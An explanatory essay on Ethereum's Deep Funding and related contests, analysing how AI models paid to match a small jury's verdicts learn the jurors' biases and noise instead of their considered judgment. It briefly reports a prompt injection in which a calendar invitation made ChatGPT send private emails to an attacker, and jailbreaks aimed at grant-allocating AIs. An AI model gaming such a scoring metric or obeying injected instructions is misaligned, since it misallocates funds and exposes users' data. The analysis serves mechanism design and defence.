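# When AI competitors learn the jury's quirks instead of what the jury values

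## How a few human verdicts settle a contest between models

Distilled human judgment is a method for valuing many items when people have time to judge only a few. Competitors, which may be AI models or traders who use them, submit values for all the items. A jury judges a small sample, and the organisers pay the competitors who came closest to the jury on that sample. The winning values then apply to all the items. Supporters of Ethereum, a blockchain network, have tested the method since 2025 to divide grant money among the software projects the network depends on.

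For example, a teacher may have 1,000 assignments to mark but time for only 100. Several models each mark all 1,000, and the teacher marks 100 herself. The model whose marks come closest to hers on those 100 wins, and its marks are used for all 1,000. Nobody knows in advance which 100 she will choose, so a careless mark on any assignment may lose a model's builder the prize.

Contests of this kind run in roughly the following order:

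1. The organisers list the items.
2. Each competitor submits a value for every item or, if the contest takes the form of a market, trades on the items it has an opinion about.
3. Jurors judge a sample. One juror's recorded answer to one question is a *verdict*, and the particular jurors whose verdicts settle a round are its *panel*.
4. The organisers score the competitors against the verdicts. They keep some verdicts back until the end, as a *holdout*, so that nobody can tune a model to them.
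5. The best model's values, or the market's prices, become the value of every item, and the competitors collect prizes or trading profits according to their accuracy.

Kleros, which runs an online court for settling disputes, describes a trading version in *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*. Traders bet on how highly Clément Lesaege, the project's chief technology officer, would rate 16 films. He would watch only five: the three with the highest market estimates, one picked at random and one he picked himself. A trader who thinks the estimate for a film is too low buys a token whose payout rises with Lesaege's rating. Trades on the 11 films he does not watch bring neither profit nor loss, but traders have to price all 16 sensibly because they do not know which five will count.

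### Buterin's proposals

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin brought the idea to Ethereum in November 2024 with *From prediction markets to info finance*. He started from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to how a question turns out, so the price serves as a forecast. He then proposed a wider discipline, info finance, whose practitioners start with a fact worth knowing and "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information from market participants" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*).

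One of Buterin's applications uses markets to approximate a trusted but slow and expensive way of making decisions, such as a jury. In a method he credits to the economist Robin Hanson, each decision gets a small market on what the jury would decide if someone convened it. In 99.99% of cases nobody does, and the organisers cancel the trades, pay everyone nothing, or treat the end of the scale nearer the average price as the answer. In the remaining 0.01%, which they might pick at random or because trading was heavy, the jury sits and its decision determines who wins or loses money. Because traders profit by predicting the jury well and lose money otherwise, prices should come to track what it would have decided. The word "distilled" comes from machine learning, where engineers distil a large model by training a smaller one to reproduce its outputs.

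Hanson's idea needs thousands of tiny markets, and tiny markets usually fail because no skilled trader will spend a day on an analysis that might earn a few hundred dollars. Buterin thinks AI could draw reasonably good information out of a market with only $10 of trading. He compares the market to an engine and the human mechanism to a steering wheel. He also suggested using this approach to fund public goods, because Ethereum grants had turned into popularity contests that favoured projects good at marketing.

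The argument assumes that the community already trusts the jury. A perfect market would copy that jury exactly, but the payments do not improve the jury itself.

Buterin returned to the subject in September 2025, when he opposed letting a single AI decide grants. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* reports that he was responding to Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch, who had described how hidden instructions in a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT search a user's private emails and send their contents to an attacker. If one AI allocates funding, Buterin wrote in the post that The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes, people will put a jailbreak (text that makes a model drop its restrictions) plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can. He preferred an open market to which anyone can contribute a model, with spot checks that anyone can trigger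 and a human jury evaluates. Such a market has many models available at once, and it gives model builders and outside speculators a financial reason to find and correct faults.

He expected the jurors to use language models as aids. In remarks quoted by AMBCrypto, he also warned that jailbreaking comes in degrees, with "lower-grade goodharting" at the milder end, which he compared to wearing a suit to look trustworthy while committing fraud. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

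The case for the jury is strong against a crude jailbreak. An applicant who fools one model corrupts only that competitor's values, and rival traders profit when a juror looks at the project and disagrees. The case is weaker against the suit, because human jurors respond to suits too.

### Deep Funding

Deep Funding is the largest attempt to carry out this plan with real money. Its organisers, some of whom work at the Ethereum Foundation, treat Ethereum as the top of a tree. Below it are the repositories (each the stored code of one software project) that contribute to Ethereum directly, and below each repository are its dependencies, the other software it uses. Owocki (2026) explains in *Deep Funding* that projects campaign for votes if a large group evaluates them all, and lobby in private if a small committee does. A tree breaks the task into many small questions, most of which models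 can answer.

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta (2025), in *Deep Funding*, define three kinds of question:

- **Value to Ethereum.** What share of the credit for Ethereum belongs to this repository? The shares of all the repositories sum to one.
- **Originality.** How much of a repository's credit belongs to its own work, and how much should pass to its dependencies? They suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which its developers built on the code of another browser, Chromium, and 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language whose makers try to keep dependencies few.
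- **Dependency shares.** How should the part that passes on be split among the dependencies? These shares also sum to one.

In a hypothetical example for the latest round, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives go-ethereum, a program for running an Ethereum node, a weight of 0.1 in a pool of $350,000, so it is due $35,000. With an originality score of 80%, it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies share $7,000. Because the answers are multiplied together, an error near the top of the tree affects every project below it.

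The contest's schedule slipped. An early announcement, *deep funding*, scheduled the release of data on 40,000 dependencies for 12 December 2024, a first sample of the jurors' verdicts for 20 January 2025 and the results for 27 February. The project's own site, *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*, later gave a submission window of 10 February to 10 May, and the contest's forum thread, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, gave a deadline of 30 June. The site called for about 15,000 weights for 34 repositories and more than 5,000 dependencies. It listed $170,000 for the repositories and $50,000 for winning models and work that shared knowledge.

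The trial that the organisers completed in late 2025 was much narrower, covering only the value of 45 repositories to Ethereum. The organisers report that expert jurors made 700 comparisons. Allan Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* puts the figure at about 650, from 45 jurors over roughly nine months, and a reply on the organisers' forum points to 628 public rows of data. Of those rows, 407 served for training and public validation, and the organisers used the rest, hidden from competitors, to decide the final ranking.

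Two contests used these verdicts at the same time. In a machine-learning competition on the platform Pond, 30 entries tried to match the jury, and the winner's weights determined how the money was divided. In a prediction market on the platform Seer, traders bet more than $10,000 on their estimates. The organisers gave ten model builders a subsidy to trade there, and five earned a profit while three made a small loss. The organisers also put about $44,000 into the market so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and got about $38,000 back. They regard the $6,000 loss as the price of the information.

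Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for moving from a competition to a market. A builder can enter many models in a competition and collect a prize for whichever happens to win, whereas a trader has to stake money on each estimate. Traders can also specialise in the repositories they know, and a market can run repeatedly with little upkeep. Yeung and colleagues add that prices need not reflect the jurors' biases if traders cannot find out who the jurors are.

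The next round put $350,000 through the market as part of Gitcoin Grants Round 24 (GG24), run by Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software through grant programmes. The trial's winning model helped choose which repositories took part. It picked 80 candidates from 201, and the organisers cut these to 53 by hand. Adding the 44 repositories carried over from the trial and the organisers' own brought the total to 98. The model also set the starting prices. This matters for anyone auditing the scheme, because whatever the model had learned from the first panel entered the second round before any new juror had given a verdict.

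Under the GG24 rules, the market's prices decide how much each repository receives, and the verdicts decide which traders profit. The only exception, according to Gitcoin's page for the round, is that an evaluator's judgment can take precedence over the prices where the organisers suspect manipulation or see high volatility. Niemerg built a new jury interface, with AI-written summaries and suggested answers, and opened it in December 2025 to anyone who owns a name on the Ethereum Name Service. A committee of three then chooses the verdicts with strong written reasons and discards the others. When the organisers reported on progress, they had about 500 verdicts from 50 people to settle markets on some 3,000 repositories, including dependencies.

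### From multipliers to shares

A juror would have little basis for saying what percentage of Ethereum's success belongs to one repository out of 98. Deep Funding therefore uses *pairwise comparisons*, asking jurors which of two projects has been more valuable and by what factor, called the *multiplier*. The organisers fit a single set of shares to all the multipliers. These shares, the *reference weights*, represent the jury's overall opinion and are used to settle the market.

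Suppose the jurors compare three projects and judge that A is worth 5 times B, B is worth 4 times C, and A is worth 10 times C. These verdicts cannot all be right, because the first two imply that A is worth 20 times C.

The fit begins by taking the natural logarithm (ln) of each multiplier. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and they give "five times more" and "five times less" the same size with opposite signs. Each project then gets a score, *a*, *b* or *c*, chosen so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the logged verdicts. Here, *a* − *b* should be near ln 5, *b* − *c* near ln 4 and *a* − *c* near ln 10. The gap between a fitted difference and the logged verdict is the residual, *r*.

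Some rule has to say how much each residual counts. Squared error is the usual choice, but it lets one wild answer dominate, because a residual ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. Huber loss, which bears the name of the statistician Peter Huber, squares small residuals and lets large ones grow only in a straight line:

H(*r*) = *r*² / 2, if |*r*| ≤ δ

H(*r*) = δ × (|*r*| − δ/2), if |*r*| > δ

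Here δ is the point where the curve turns into the line. A write-up in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* sets it to 1, which corresponds to a verdict off by a factor of about 2.7. The fitted scores minimize the sum of H(*r*) over all the verdicts.

| Verdict | Logarithm | Fitted difference | Fitted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 5 times B | 1.609 | 1.378 | 3.97 |
| B is worth 4 times C | 1.386 | 1.155 | 3.17 |
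| A is worth 10 times C | 2.303 | 2.534 | 12.60 |

Each residual has a size of 0.231, so the fit spreads the contradiction evenly and changes every multiplier by a factor of 1.26. The last step turns the scores back into shares. With *c* set to zero, the exponentials of the three scores are 12.60, 3.17 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives reference weights of 75.1% for A, 18.9% for B and 6.0% for C.

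All the residuals in this example are small, so squared error would have given the same answer. If a second juror says that A is worth 999 times B, squared error raises A's share to 94.9% and cuts B's to 2.6%, barely ahead of C's. Huber loss gives A 84.3%, B 10.9% and C 4.8%. Under Huber loss, a verdict's influence on the fit stops growing once its residual exceeds δ, so in this example any multiplier above about 21 would have produced the same shares as 999. The extreme verdict still cost B more than two-fifths of its money.

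The figure of 999 comes from the trial. Niemerg reports that one juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in Solidity, and that Solidity received roughly 25% of all the funding after the fit. The interface gave the juror no way to see this effect.

The organisers' choice of formula also affects payouts. Yeung and colleagues used Huber loss for the market and squared error on the logarithms for the competition on Pond, although both drew on the same jury. David Gasquez, a contestant, writes in his notes *Deep Funding* that the formula has a very large effect on what competitors and projects earn. He adds that the Huber fit in the pilot gave some projects weights that jurors found unreasonable, such as 30% for the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum.

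The organisers score competitors on Pond with the same arithmetic. They take the ratio between two of a competitor's shares, compare its logarithm with the logarithm of the verdict, and add up the losses. A competitor who submitted 60%, 30% and 10% for A, B and C would have a mean squared error of 0.39 on the three original verdicts. The reference weights score 0.053, and no set of shares can do better, because the verdicts contradict one another. With real juries the leftover error is larger and the fit is harder to check by eye. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, for example, one entrant in the 2025 contest describes fitting 45 scores to 374 comparisons.

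Competitors earn money by matching the verdicts a few jurors recorded, which reflect the jurors' biases and passing noise as well as their knowledge. A competitor that also learns to predict these errors can therefore win the contest and set thousands of values while moving away from the jurors' considered judgment, meaning the answers they would endorse with full information, time and discussion.

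## What the verdicts are supposed to stand for

Suppose a juror says that a famous wallet, a program for holding and spending cryptocurrency, is worth 20 times as much to Ethereum as an obscure library the wallet needs to sign transactions. She uses the wallet every day and has never heard of the library. After half an hour of reading, she learns that dozens of other projects use the same library and that a fault in it would put their users' money at risk, so she lowers her answer to 4. By then the contest is over. One competitor submitted a multiplier of 18 for this pair and another submitted 5, and the organisers paid the one who submitted 18 because the juror's recorded verdict was 20.

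Whether they paid the right competitor depends on what the 20 was evidence of. Until a designer decides that, nobody can distinguish a model that has learned something about software from one that has learned a juror's habits. The 20 might be a poor measurement of a true value, the final word, an expression of one juror's values that is as legitimate as other jurors', or a hasty version of her considered judgment. People who hold these different views disagree about which verdicts are errors.

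### A true value that jurors estimate

Yeung and colleagues take the measurement view in the mathematics of their market. They assume every project has a true weight, which they say "cannot be measured in practice", and treat the jurors' figure as an estimate of it. Because the jury is small, they expect the estimate to vary widely and perhaps to be biased.

On this view a whole jury can be wrong. If no juror has heard of the library, their agreement does not make it less useful, and a competitor who has studied the code may be closer to the truth than the panel that scores him. The view also explains why organisers should take care with their jurors. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) recounts an example from the philosopher David Enoch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge her watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time does not depend on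 what the watch shows. Giving a juror better information would be like charging the battery.

Part of a project's value does depend on matters of fact, such as how many projects use the library, what would stop working without it and how long a replacement would take. The juror who said 20 didn't know these facts, but learning them might not reverse her ranking. If the wallet's developers could replace the library in a weekend, the wallet may well deserve more. But Yeung and colleagues define a weight as the share of credit a project *deserves*, and inspecting the code can't settle whether credit should follow usage, difficulty of replacement or hours of work. They concede that these markets are settled by jurors' subjective assessments, not by an objective truth about the world. Gasquez, the contestant, puts the jurors' "ground truth" in quotation marks in his notes. He observes that pattern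 recognition researchers could score a program by how often it classified objects correctly, and asks what the equivalent would be for Deep Funding. An auditor who takes the measurement view can therefore check the jurors' facts but has nothing to check their weights against.

### The verdict as the final word

A community that lets a jury divide its money has chosen who decides. In a court or an election, the outcome is the result itself, not an estimate of some other result. If Deep Funding's juries work the same way, the competitor who said 18 did the job well, and the only errors are failures of procedure, such as a typing slip, a misread question or a juror with a hidden stake in the wallet. The main advantage of this view is that nobody has to claim to know a juror's mind better than she does. It also protects losing projects from an organiser who wants to explain away an inconvenient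 verdict.

Taken strictly, though, the view leaves jurors nothing to learn. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that if a person's disapproval of something were enough to make it wrong for her, she could never be mistaken and would have no reason to reflect. The juror who moved from 20 to 4 would have changed her verdict without correcting a mistake. The judgments of real courts are final, but legal systems provide appeals because judges can get things wrong, and everyone understands what it means to say that a court convicted an innocent person.

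The comparison also fails for projects that nobody judged. A court's ruling binds the parties who came before it, whereas the organisers of a contest extend a few hundred verdicts to thousands of projects. Nobody would seat a candidate because a good forecaster predicted that she would have won an election that never took place. A community may agree to be bound by such forecasts, but it then needs a reason to think them good, and it can't appeal to the jury's decision, because the jury never judged those projects. Extending the verdicts is even harder to justify if, as Simon et al. (2008) suggest, people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without constraining their future decisions. A juror's verdict on one pair would then be weak evidence of what she would have said about another.

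### Jurors with different values

Kirwin, writing about the philosophy of value, points out that when one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut butter, it would be strange to insist that one of them is mistaken. Jurors may differ in the same way. A security researcher may give credit to whatever would cause the most damage if it failed, and a company founder to whatever brings in new users. Both can know all the facts about the wallet and the library and still disagree.

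Averaging then produces an answer that no juror gave. If the founder says the wallet is worth 4 times the library and the researcher says the library is worth 4 times the wallet, the natural logs of their wallet-to-library ratios are +1.386 and −1.386. A squared-error fit to this pair gives zero, which means the two projects deserve equal money, though each juror thinks one is far more valuable. On the pluralist view, the error is in the average, not in either verdict. Gasquez suggests letting developers, funders and users each keep their own weights for the same projects, so that whoever provides the money can choose among the sets of weights.

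That proposal makes explicit the choice of how much each group should count, which a single average hides. Someone still has to make that choice to divide the money. Pluralism can also excuse disagreements that come from ignorance. The juror who had never heard of the library could say that she simply has different values from the researcher, and a single verdict would not show otherwise. Their disagreement is a difference in values only if it remains once both know the same facts.

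### The jurors' considered judgment

This suggests taking the jurors' own values as the target, but as they would express them under good conditions. The idea is an old one in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls called a judgment *considered* when the person making it had the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. That person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. An auditor can check for these conditions. Yeung and colleagues invite project maintainers to score their own dependencies. Maintainers have the ability to do this and no stake in the answer. Asking them how much of the credit their own project should keep would break the last condition, because a higher score would leave them more money.

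Rawls also proposed discarding judgments that people make hesitantly. Critics reply that hesitant judgments may still contain something worth keeping. In a jury, the proposal would also leave the organisers with confident verdicts about famous projects, because jurors hesitate most over projects they have never heard of. Discarding hesitant judgments might not even remove the verdict of the juror who said 20, who may have been quite sure of it.

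For Rawls, considered judgments were only a starting point. In the method he called reflective equilibrium, a person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles and adjusts either until they agree. The juror might believe that credit should follow what would break if a project vanished, and notice that her 20 does not fit. She could lower the figure, or decide that she also cares about attracting new users and amend the principle. Philosophers call the equilibrium wide when the person has also considered rival principles and the arguments for them. Rawls's ideal was to consider all of them, though he doubted that anyone could.

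On this view the 20 was an error because the juror herself abandoned it, and the competitor who said 5 deserved the prize. The view doesn't require a true weight that no one can observe, or treating a hurried answer as final. But it does depend on there being a definite answer the juror would give on reflection, and psychologists and philosophers have given reasons to doubt that.

#### Preferences that people build while answering

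In a 1973 study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gambles to people in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* that people chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the other one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit the finding, controlling for 13 possible flaws, and found the same reversals.

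The same person can thus show opposite preferences when asked which of two things is better and when asked for a quantity. In a road safety study by Amos Tversky and his colleagues, 67% of people asked to choose between two programmes took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The researchers proposed that people rely more on the most prominent feature when they choose than when they match quantities. Deep Funding asks jurors to choose and give a quantity in the same comparison, so a juror could pick the wallet because it is famous and set the multiplier by some other consideration.

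Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, rather than looking up ones they already hold. Some answers can still be better than others. In later experiments, economists eliminated the reversals with markets in which people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. It is hard to say whether those people had discovered what they preferred or had learned to be consistent. Slovic and two colleagues advise survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Similarly, a juror may not have a considered judgment until somebody sets up the conditions for forming one.

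Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that if a patient forms her preference while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to build that preference and has to avoid dominating her. Whoever writes a juror's briefing, whether a person or a language model, is in the same position.

#### Objections to the ideal juror

Philosophers have spent decades on a more ambitious version of the idea, in which a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that this is unworkable, partly because the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises two more problems, according to Norlin's (1995) review. The fully informed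 adviser may care about things the actual person does not, and so lack authority over her. The adviser also may not be a coherent character, because to appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, she would have to change so completely from one to the other that no stable personality remained to compare them.

The incoherence problem hardly affects a jury, because comparing two pieces of software does not require anyone to become a different person. The authority problem is more serious. A juror who spends a year studying signing libraries may come back caring about elegant code, which the people who appointed her never wanted to fund. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to advisers who know everything about their options, and that Rosati herself uses a more modest standard, in which a person is free of distress and aware of the available information. A jury can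 meet that standard, but somebody has to decide how much information is enough, and any cutoff can look arbitrary. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of this debate, cites the philosopher Don Loeb's concern that people's judgments of what is good keep changing as more information arrives.

Enoch's criticism is more fundamental. If a person's attitudes make things good for her, he argues, improving them cannot be like charging a watch, because they have no independent fact to match, as a watch has the correct time. He and other critics suspect that philosophers idealise desires to reach answers they already wanted. Sobel replied in 2009 that the reason is simpler, and that the person should be responding to the options as they really are. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the testers let her cleanse her palate between flavours,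 make sure she is equally hungry each time, vary the order, and run the test double-blind so that they cannot steer the result. Sobel's reply works well for the library, since the juror's 20 was a response to a project she knew nothing about. It helps less where jurors know the facts and disagree about how to weigh them.

### Where reflection stops

Reflection may not have a single end point. Rawls accepted that two people might reach different equilibria, and that the same person might reach different ones depending on her initial judgments and the course of her reflection. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that when equilibria differ, people should trace where they diverged and ask which step they would now revise. If neither side finds a mistake, he accepts both as justified. That is a reasonable answer for philosophers, but competition organisers must still decide how to divide a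 fixed sum.

Reflection does not remove every quirk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which found that the order and framing of questions swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. A juror who sees the wallet case before the library case might still be influenced by that order after an hour of honest thought.

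Somebody also has to decide when reflection is complete. If jurors decide, the hasty ones will stop at once. If the organisers decide case by case, they can keep a juror reading until she says something they like, which is the kind of rigging Enoch suspects. A rule the organisers publish before anyone votes avoids both problems, although it will be somewhat arbitrary.

### A working definition

For the purposes of designing or auditing a contest, a juror's considered judgment can therefore be defined as follows:

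*The considered judgment is the verdict a juror records at the end of a procedure, specified in advance, that fixes the information she receives, the time she spends and the discussion she takes part in.*

An auditor can then express a verdict's error as a number. If *v* is the multiplier the juror first recorded and *c* is the one she gives after the procedure, the error is ln *v* − ln *c*. For the wallet and the library it is ln 20 − ln 4, or about 1.61, and a juror whose answer does not change has an error of zero. An organiser might give each juror 30 minutes with a file on both projects that lists who uses them, what could replace them and what faults they have had. The juror would then spend an hour with two other jurors and answer again, with the projects in random order and no suggested answer on the screen. Following the example of Sobel's ice-cream testers, the people who write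 the file should not know which competitor it would help.

Under this definition, a panel can complete the procedure and still be wrong about a fact that nobody in the room knows. The definition also gives a considered judgment for each juror, not for the community, so the organisers still have to decide how to combine the founder's values with the researcher's, and whether people outside the jury should count. It treats a juror who changes her answer because she is tired, or because a forceful colleague wore her down, the same as one who learned something. Auditors can look for this by repeating the procedure with a different file and different discussants. If the two runs lead to very different verdicts, the considered judgment on that question is not settled enough to call the original verdict an error.

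## What a competitor is paid to predict

The juror who valued the wallet at 20 times the library, and later settled on 4, was off by a factor of 5. Perhaps most people who could serve on the jury overrate a famous wallet by a factor of 2. This juror also uses the wallet every day, which may add another factor of 2 that other jurors don't share. The remaining factor of 1.25 would then be chance, since she had just compared two very unequal projects and would have said 16 on another day. Together, these give 4 × 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 20.

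Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so any verdict splits into four parts:

*v* = *c* + *s* + *b* + *e*

Here *c* is the considered value, the average of the considered judgments of everyone who might serve as a juror. The shared bias, *s*, is the average error of that pool. The juror-specific bias, *b*, is one juror's stable departure from that average, and it averages zero across the pool because *s* already includes whatever the jurors have in common. The noise, *e*, would not recur if someone asked her the same question again. For shares of a budget, the sum works without logarithms and each part is in percentage points.

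The juror-specific part also contains real differences in values, such as those between the founder and the researcher. A bias that jurors share matters only if it affects some projects more than others, because overrating every project by the same factor would not change the shares.

### The best-paid answer

Suppose a competitor submits *x* and loses (*v* − *x*)², the squared error. Let *m* be the verdict he should expect on average, given everything he knows, and let E stand for the average over everything he doesn't know. Then

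E[(*v* − *x*)²] = E[(*v* − *m*)²] + (*m* − *x*)²

The competitor's submission *x* cannot change E[(*v* − *m*)²], the spread of the verdict *v* around his expectation *m*. He can reduce (*m* − *x*)² to zero by submitting *m*. The expected verdict therefore earns him the highest expected reward, and the considered value helps him only as far as it helps him predict the verdict.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that paying by squared error rewards forecasters for reporting their estimate of the mean, while paying by absolute error rewards them for reporting their estimate of the median. Huber loss combines the two, so its target lies in between. A bias that most jurors share shifts both the mean and the median, so an organiser can't remove it by switching formulas. Scoring on logarithms does change which average a competitor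 should report. A competitor who thinks a multiplier is equally likely to be 2 or 50 should submit 10, whose logarithm is midway between theirs, instead of 26, the ordinary average.

What the competitor should submit for the wallet and the library depends on what he can find out:

- If he does not know who the jurors are, the juror-specific bias and the noise average out to zero. He submits *c* + *s*, which is 4 × 2 = 8.
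- If he knows who the juror is and has seen her answer other questions, he can predict her leaning too. He submits *c* + *s* + *b*, or 16.
- If her verdict has leaked, he submits 20, noise included, and loses nothing.

He does not submit 4 in any of these cases. A holdout prevents the leak, but it protects less against juror-specific bias if the same people gave both the published and the hidden verdicts, since a model can then learn each person's leanings from the published ones.

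### The hidden-juror argument

Yeung and colleagues, who call their market a "denoisifier", offer a reason to think that a market can avoid the jurors' biases. In their design, a token pays out whatever share the jury gives a project. The expected payout is the project's true weight plus the jurors' expected bias, so a perfectly informed trader buys or sells until the price equals that sum. But if the organisers choose the jurors after trading, or conceal their names until it ends, the jurors' bias is not public information, and Yeung and colleagues conclude that traders will move the price to the true weight alone. Traders also cannot foresee random variation in the jury's figure, so the price should be less noisy than that figure.

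The claim about noise holds up, but the claim about bias depends on using one term for both the bias of particular jurors and the bias shared by everyone in the pool. Concealing the panel removes the juror-specific part, because a trader who can't tell whether the founder or the researcher will sit has no reason to lean either way. The shared part remains, because any panel the organisers draw will have it. A trader can predict it without the jurors' names if he knows how people like them usually answer.

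A competitor can learn to predict a jury's verdicts from its past ones. Suppose that one juror's verdict on a project typically differs from the pool's average by 5 percentage points. The average of 25 past verdicts by different jurors would typically be within about 1 point of the pool's average (5/√25). No number of verdicts would show how much of that average reflects the jurors' considered view of the project's value and how much reflects bias, but a competitor is paid to predict the total, so he doesn't need to separate them. His model may have learned only that projects with many followers get high marks, and he may sincerely believe it has learned what the projects are worth.

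A trader can also predict a shared bias without any past verdicts. Common sense suggests that people overrate names they recognise. If the jury's interface shows every juror the same default value, it pulls their answers towards that number, which anyone with access to the interface can look up. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* treated the pre-filled weights as his strongest clue.

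The argument holds if, for every project, traders expect an average shared bias of zero given everything they know. That could be true in the first round of a new kind of contest, when there are no earlier verdicts and no reason to suspect an error in one direction. It could also be true if the jurors have no shared bias. Uncertainty about the bias isn't enough. A trader who thinks a bias of 4 points and no bias are equally likely expects a bias of 2 points, and he will trade on it. The argument also needs traders who can estimate the true weight from something other than jurors' verdicts, because a model trained on verdicts learns the bias along with the value. Every round of published verdicts makes both conditions harder to meet.

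### Five jurors or fifty

Suppose a project deserves 10% on reflection and the jurors share a bias of +4 points, so the expected verdict is 14%. For illustration, let the juror-specific bias have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise a standard deviation of 4, so a single juror's verdict has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25. The panel's figure is the average of its jurors' verdicts, so its variance is 25 divided by the number of jurors. A competitor's expected loss is that variance plus the squared distance between the competitor's prediction and 14.

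| What the competitor submits | Expected loss, 5 jurors | Expected loss, 50 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Considered value (10) | 21 | 16.5 |
| Considered value plus shared bias (14) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 14 plus the known leanings of this panel | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| The leaked figure | 0 | 0 |

On average, the model that submits 10 loses 16 more than the model that submits 14. This gap is the square of the panel's 4-point bias, so it is the same with 5 jurors or 50. But adding jurors makes the worse model more likely to win. The better model wins only when the panel's figure falls closer to 10 than to 14. If the verdicts follow a bell curve, that happens about 19% of the time with 5 jurors and about 0.2% of the time with 50.

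The benefit of hiding the jurors is the difference between the rows for 14 and for 14 plus known leanings, which is 1.8 with 5 jurors and 0.18 with 50, so hiding them helps small panels most. The market's "denoising" also helps. A 5-juror figure has an expected squared distance of 21 from the considered value, compared with 16 for a market price of 14. With 50 jurors, the market only reduces it from 16.5 to 16. In a pool of $350,000, the remaining error of 4 points gives the project an extra $14,000 at the other projects' expense.

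A competitor who aims at the considered value can still win if his rivals aim at value plus bias but estimate it badly enough. Suppose his estimates have a typical error of 2 points and a rival's have a typical error of 5. Leaving aside the panel's own variation, his expected loss is 20, with 16 from the shared bias and 4 from his own error, while the rival's is 25. Competitors who know little about software therefore gain more from learning about it than from studying the jury. Once their typical error is smaller than the shared bias, they have more to gain from learning the bias.

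### Picking the luckiest model

Contests usually pick one winner from many entries, and with few verdicts a lucky entry is likely to win. Suppose 100 models are equally good and chance shifts each one's score independently. The best score will lie about 2.5 standard errors ahead of the average, which is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. If a model's loss on a single verdict typically differs by 10 from its long-run average, its average loss over 25 verdicts will typically be off by 2, and the winner will look about 5 better than it is. Over 400 verdicts, the winner will look only about 1.25 better than it is. The winner got ahead because its errors happened to match the leanings and noise of this panel, and that match will not carry over to the thousands of projects that nobody judged.

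In the Deep Funding trial, 30 entries competed on 221 hidden rows. The best of 30 equally good entries should lead the average by about 2.0 standard errors by luck alone, or 1.4 on the same assumptions. This may understate the effect of luck, because about 45 jurors supplied all the rows and one juror's leaning can recur in many of them. It may also overstate the effect, because competitors who train on the same public data submit similar models.

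For comparison, MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how often a forecaster who is always 10 points off would beat one who knows the true probabilities in a forecasting tournament. For events with close to even odds, this happens 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400. MacKay won the first World Cup tournament at his own mathematics department by a margin of 0.002. He estimates that a gap of about 0.02 would be convincing, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

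The effect can be much stranger with many contestants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants forecasting 100 events, with error levels spread evenly across the field from zero to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. They made nearly the same predictions and so got nearly the same score, while the weaker forecasters' predictions varied enough for a few to land on the right side by chance. The paradox faded when Aldous gave even the best contestants errors of 10 or 15 points, though they still won less often than one might guess. He warns that his model treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas people who work from the same evidence tend to err in the same direction.

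More verdicts solve this problem. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* shows that if everyone reports honestly, the number of events needed to find a nearly optimal forecaster grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants, so going from 100 entrants to 10,000 at most doubles it. But "optimal" here means best at predicting whatever settles the contest. When a jury settles it, a larger holdout therefore makes it easier to find the model closest to *c* + *s*.

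### Prizes for rank

Many contests pay competitors by rank. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes one in which builders had 36 hours to predict how much money each project would receive in a Gitcoin round. The organisers gave $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 to the closest three of 11 entries. Under these rules, a competitor who narrowly misses third place earns no more than the one who finishes last, so he may gain by submitting something other than his best estimate.

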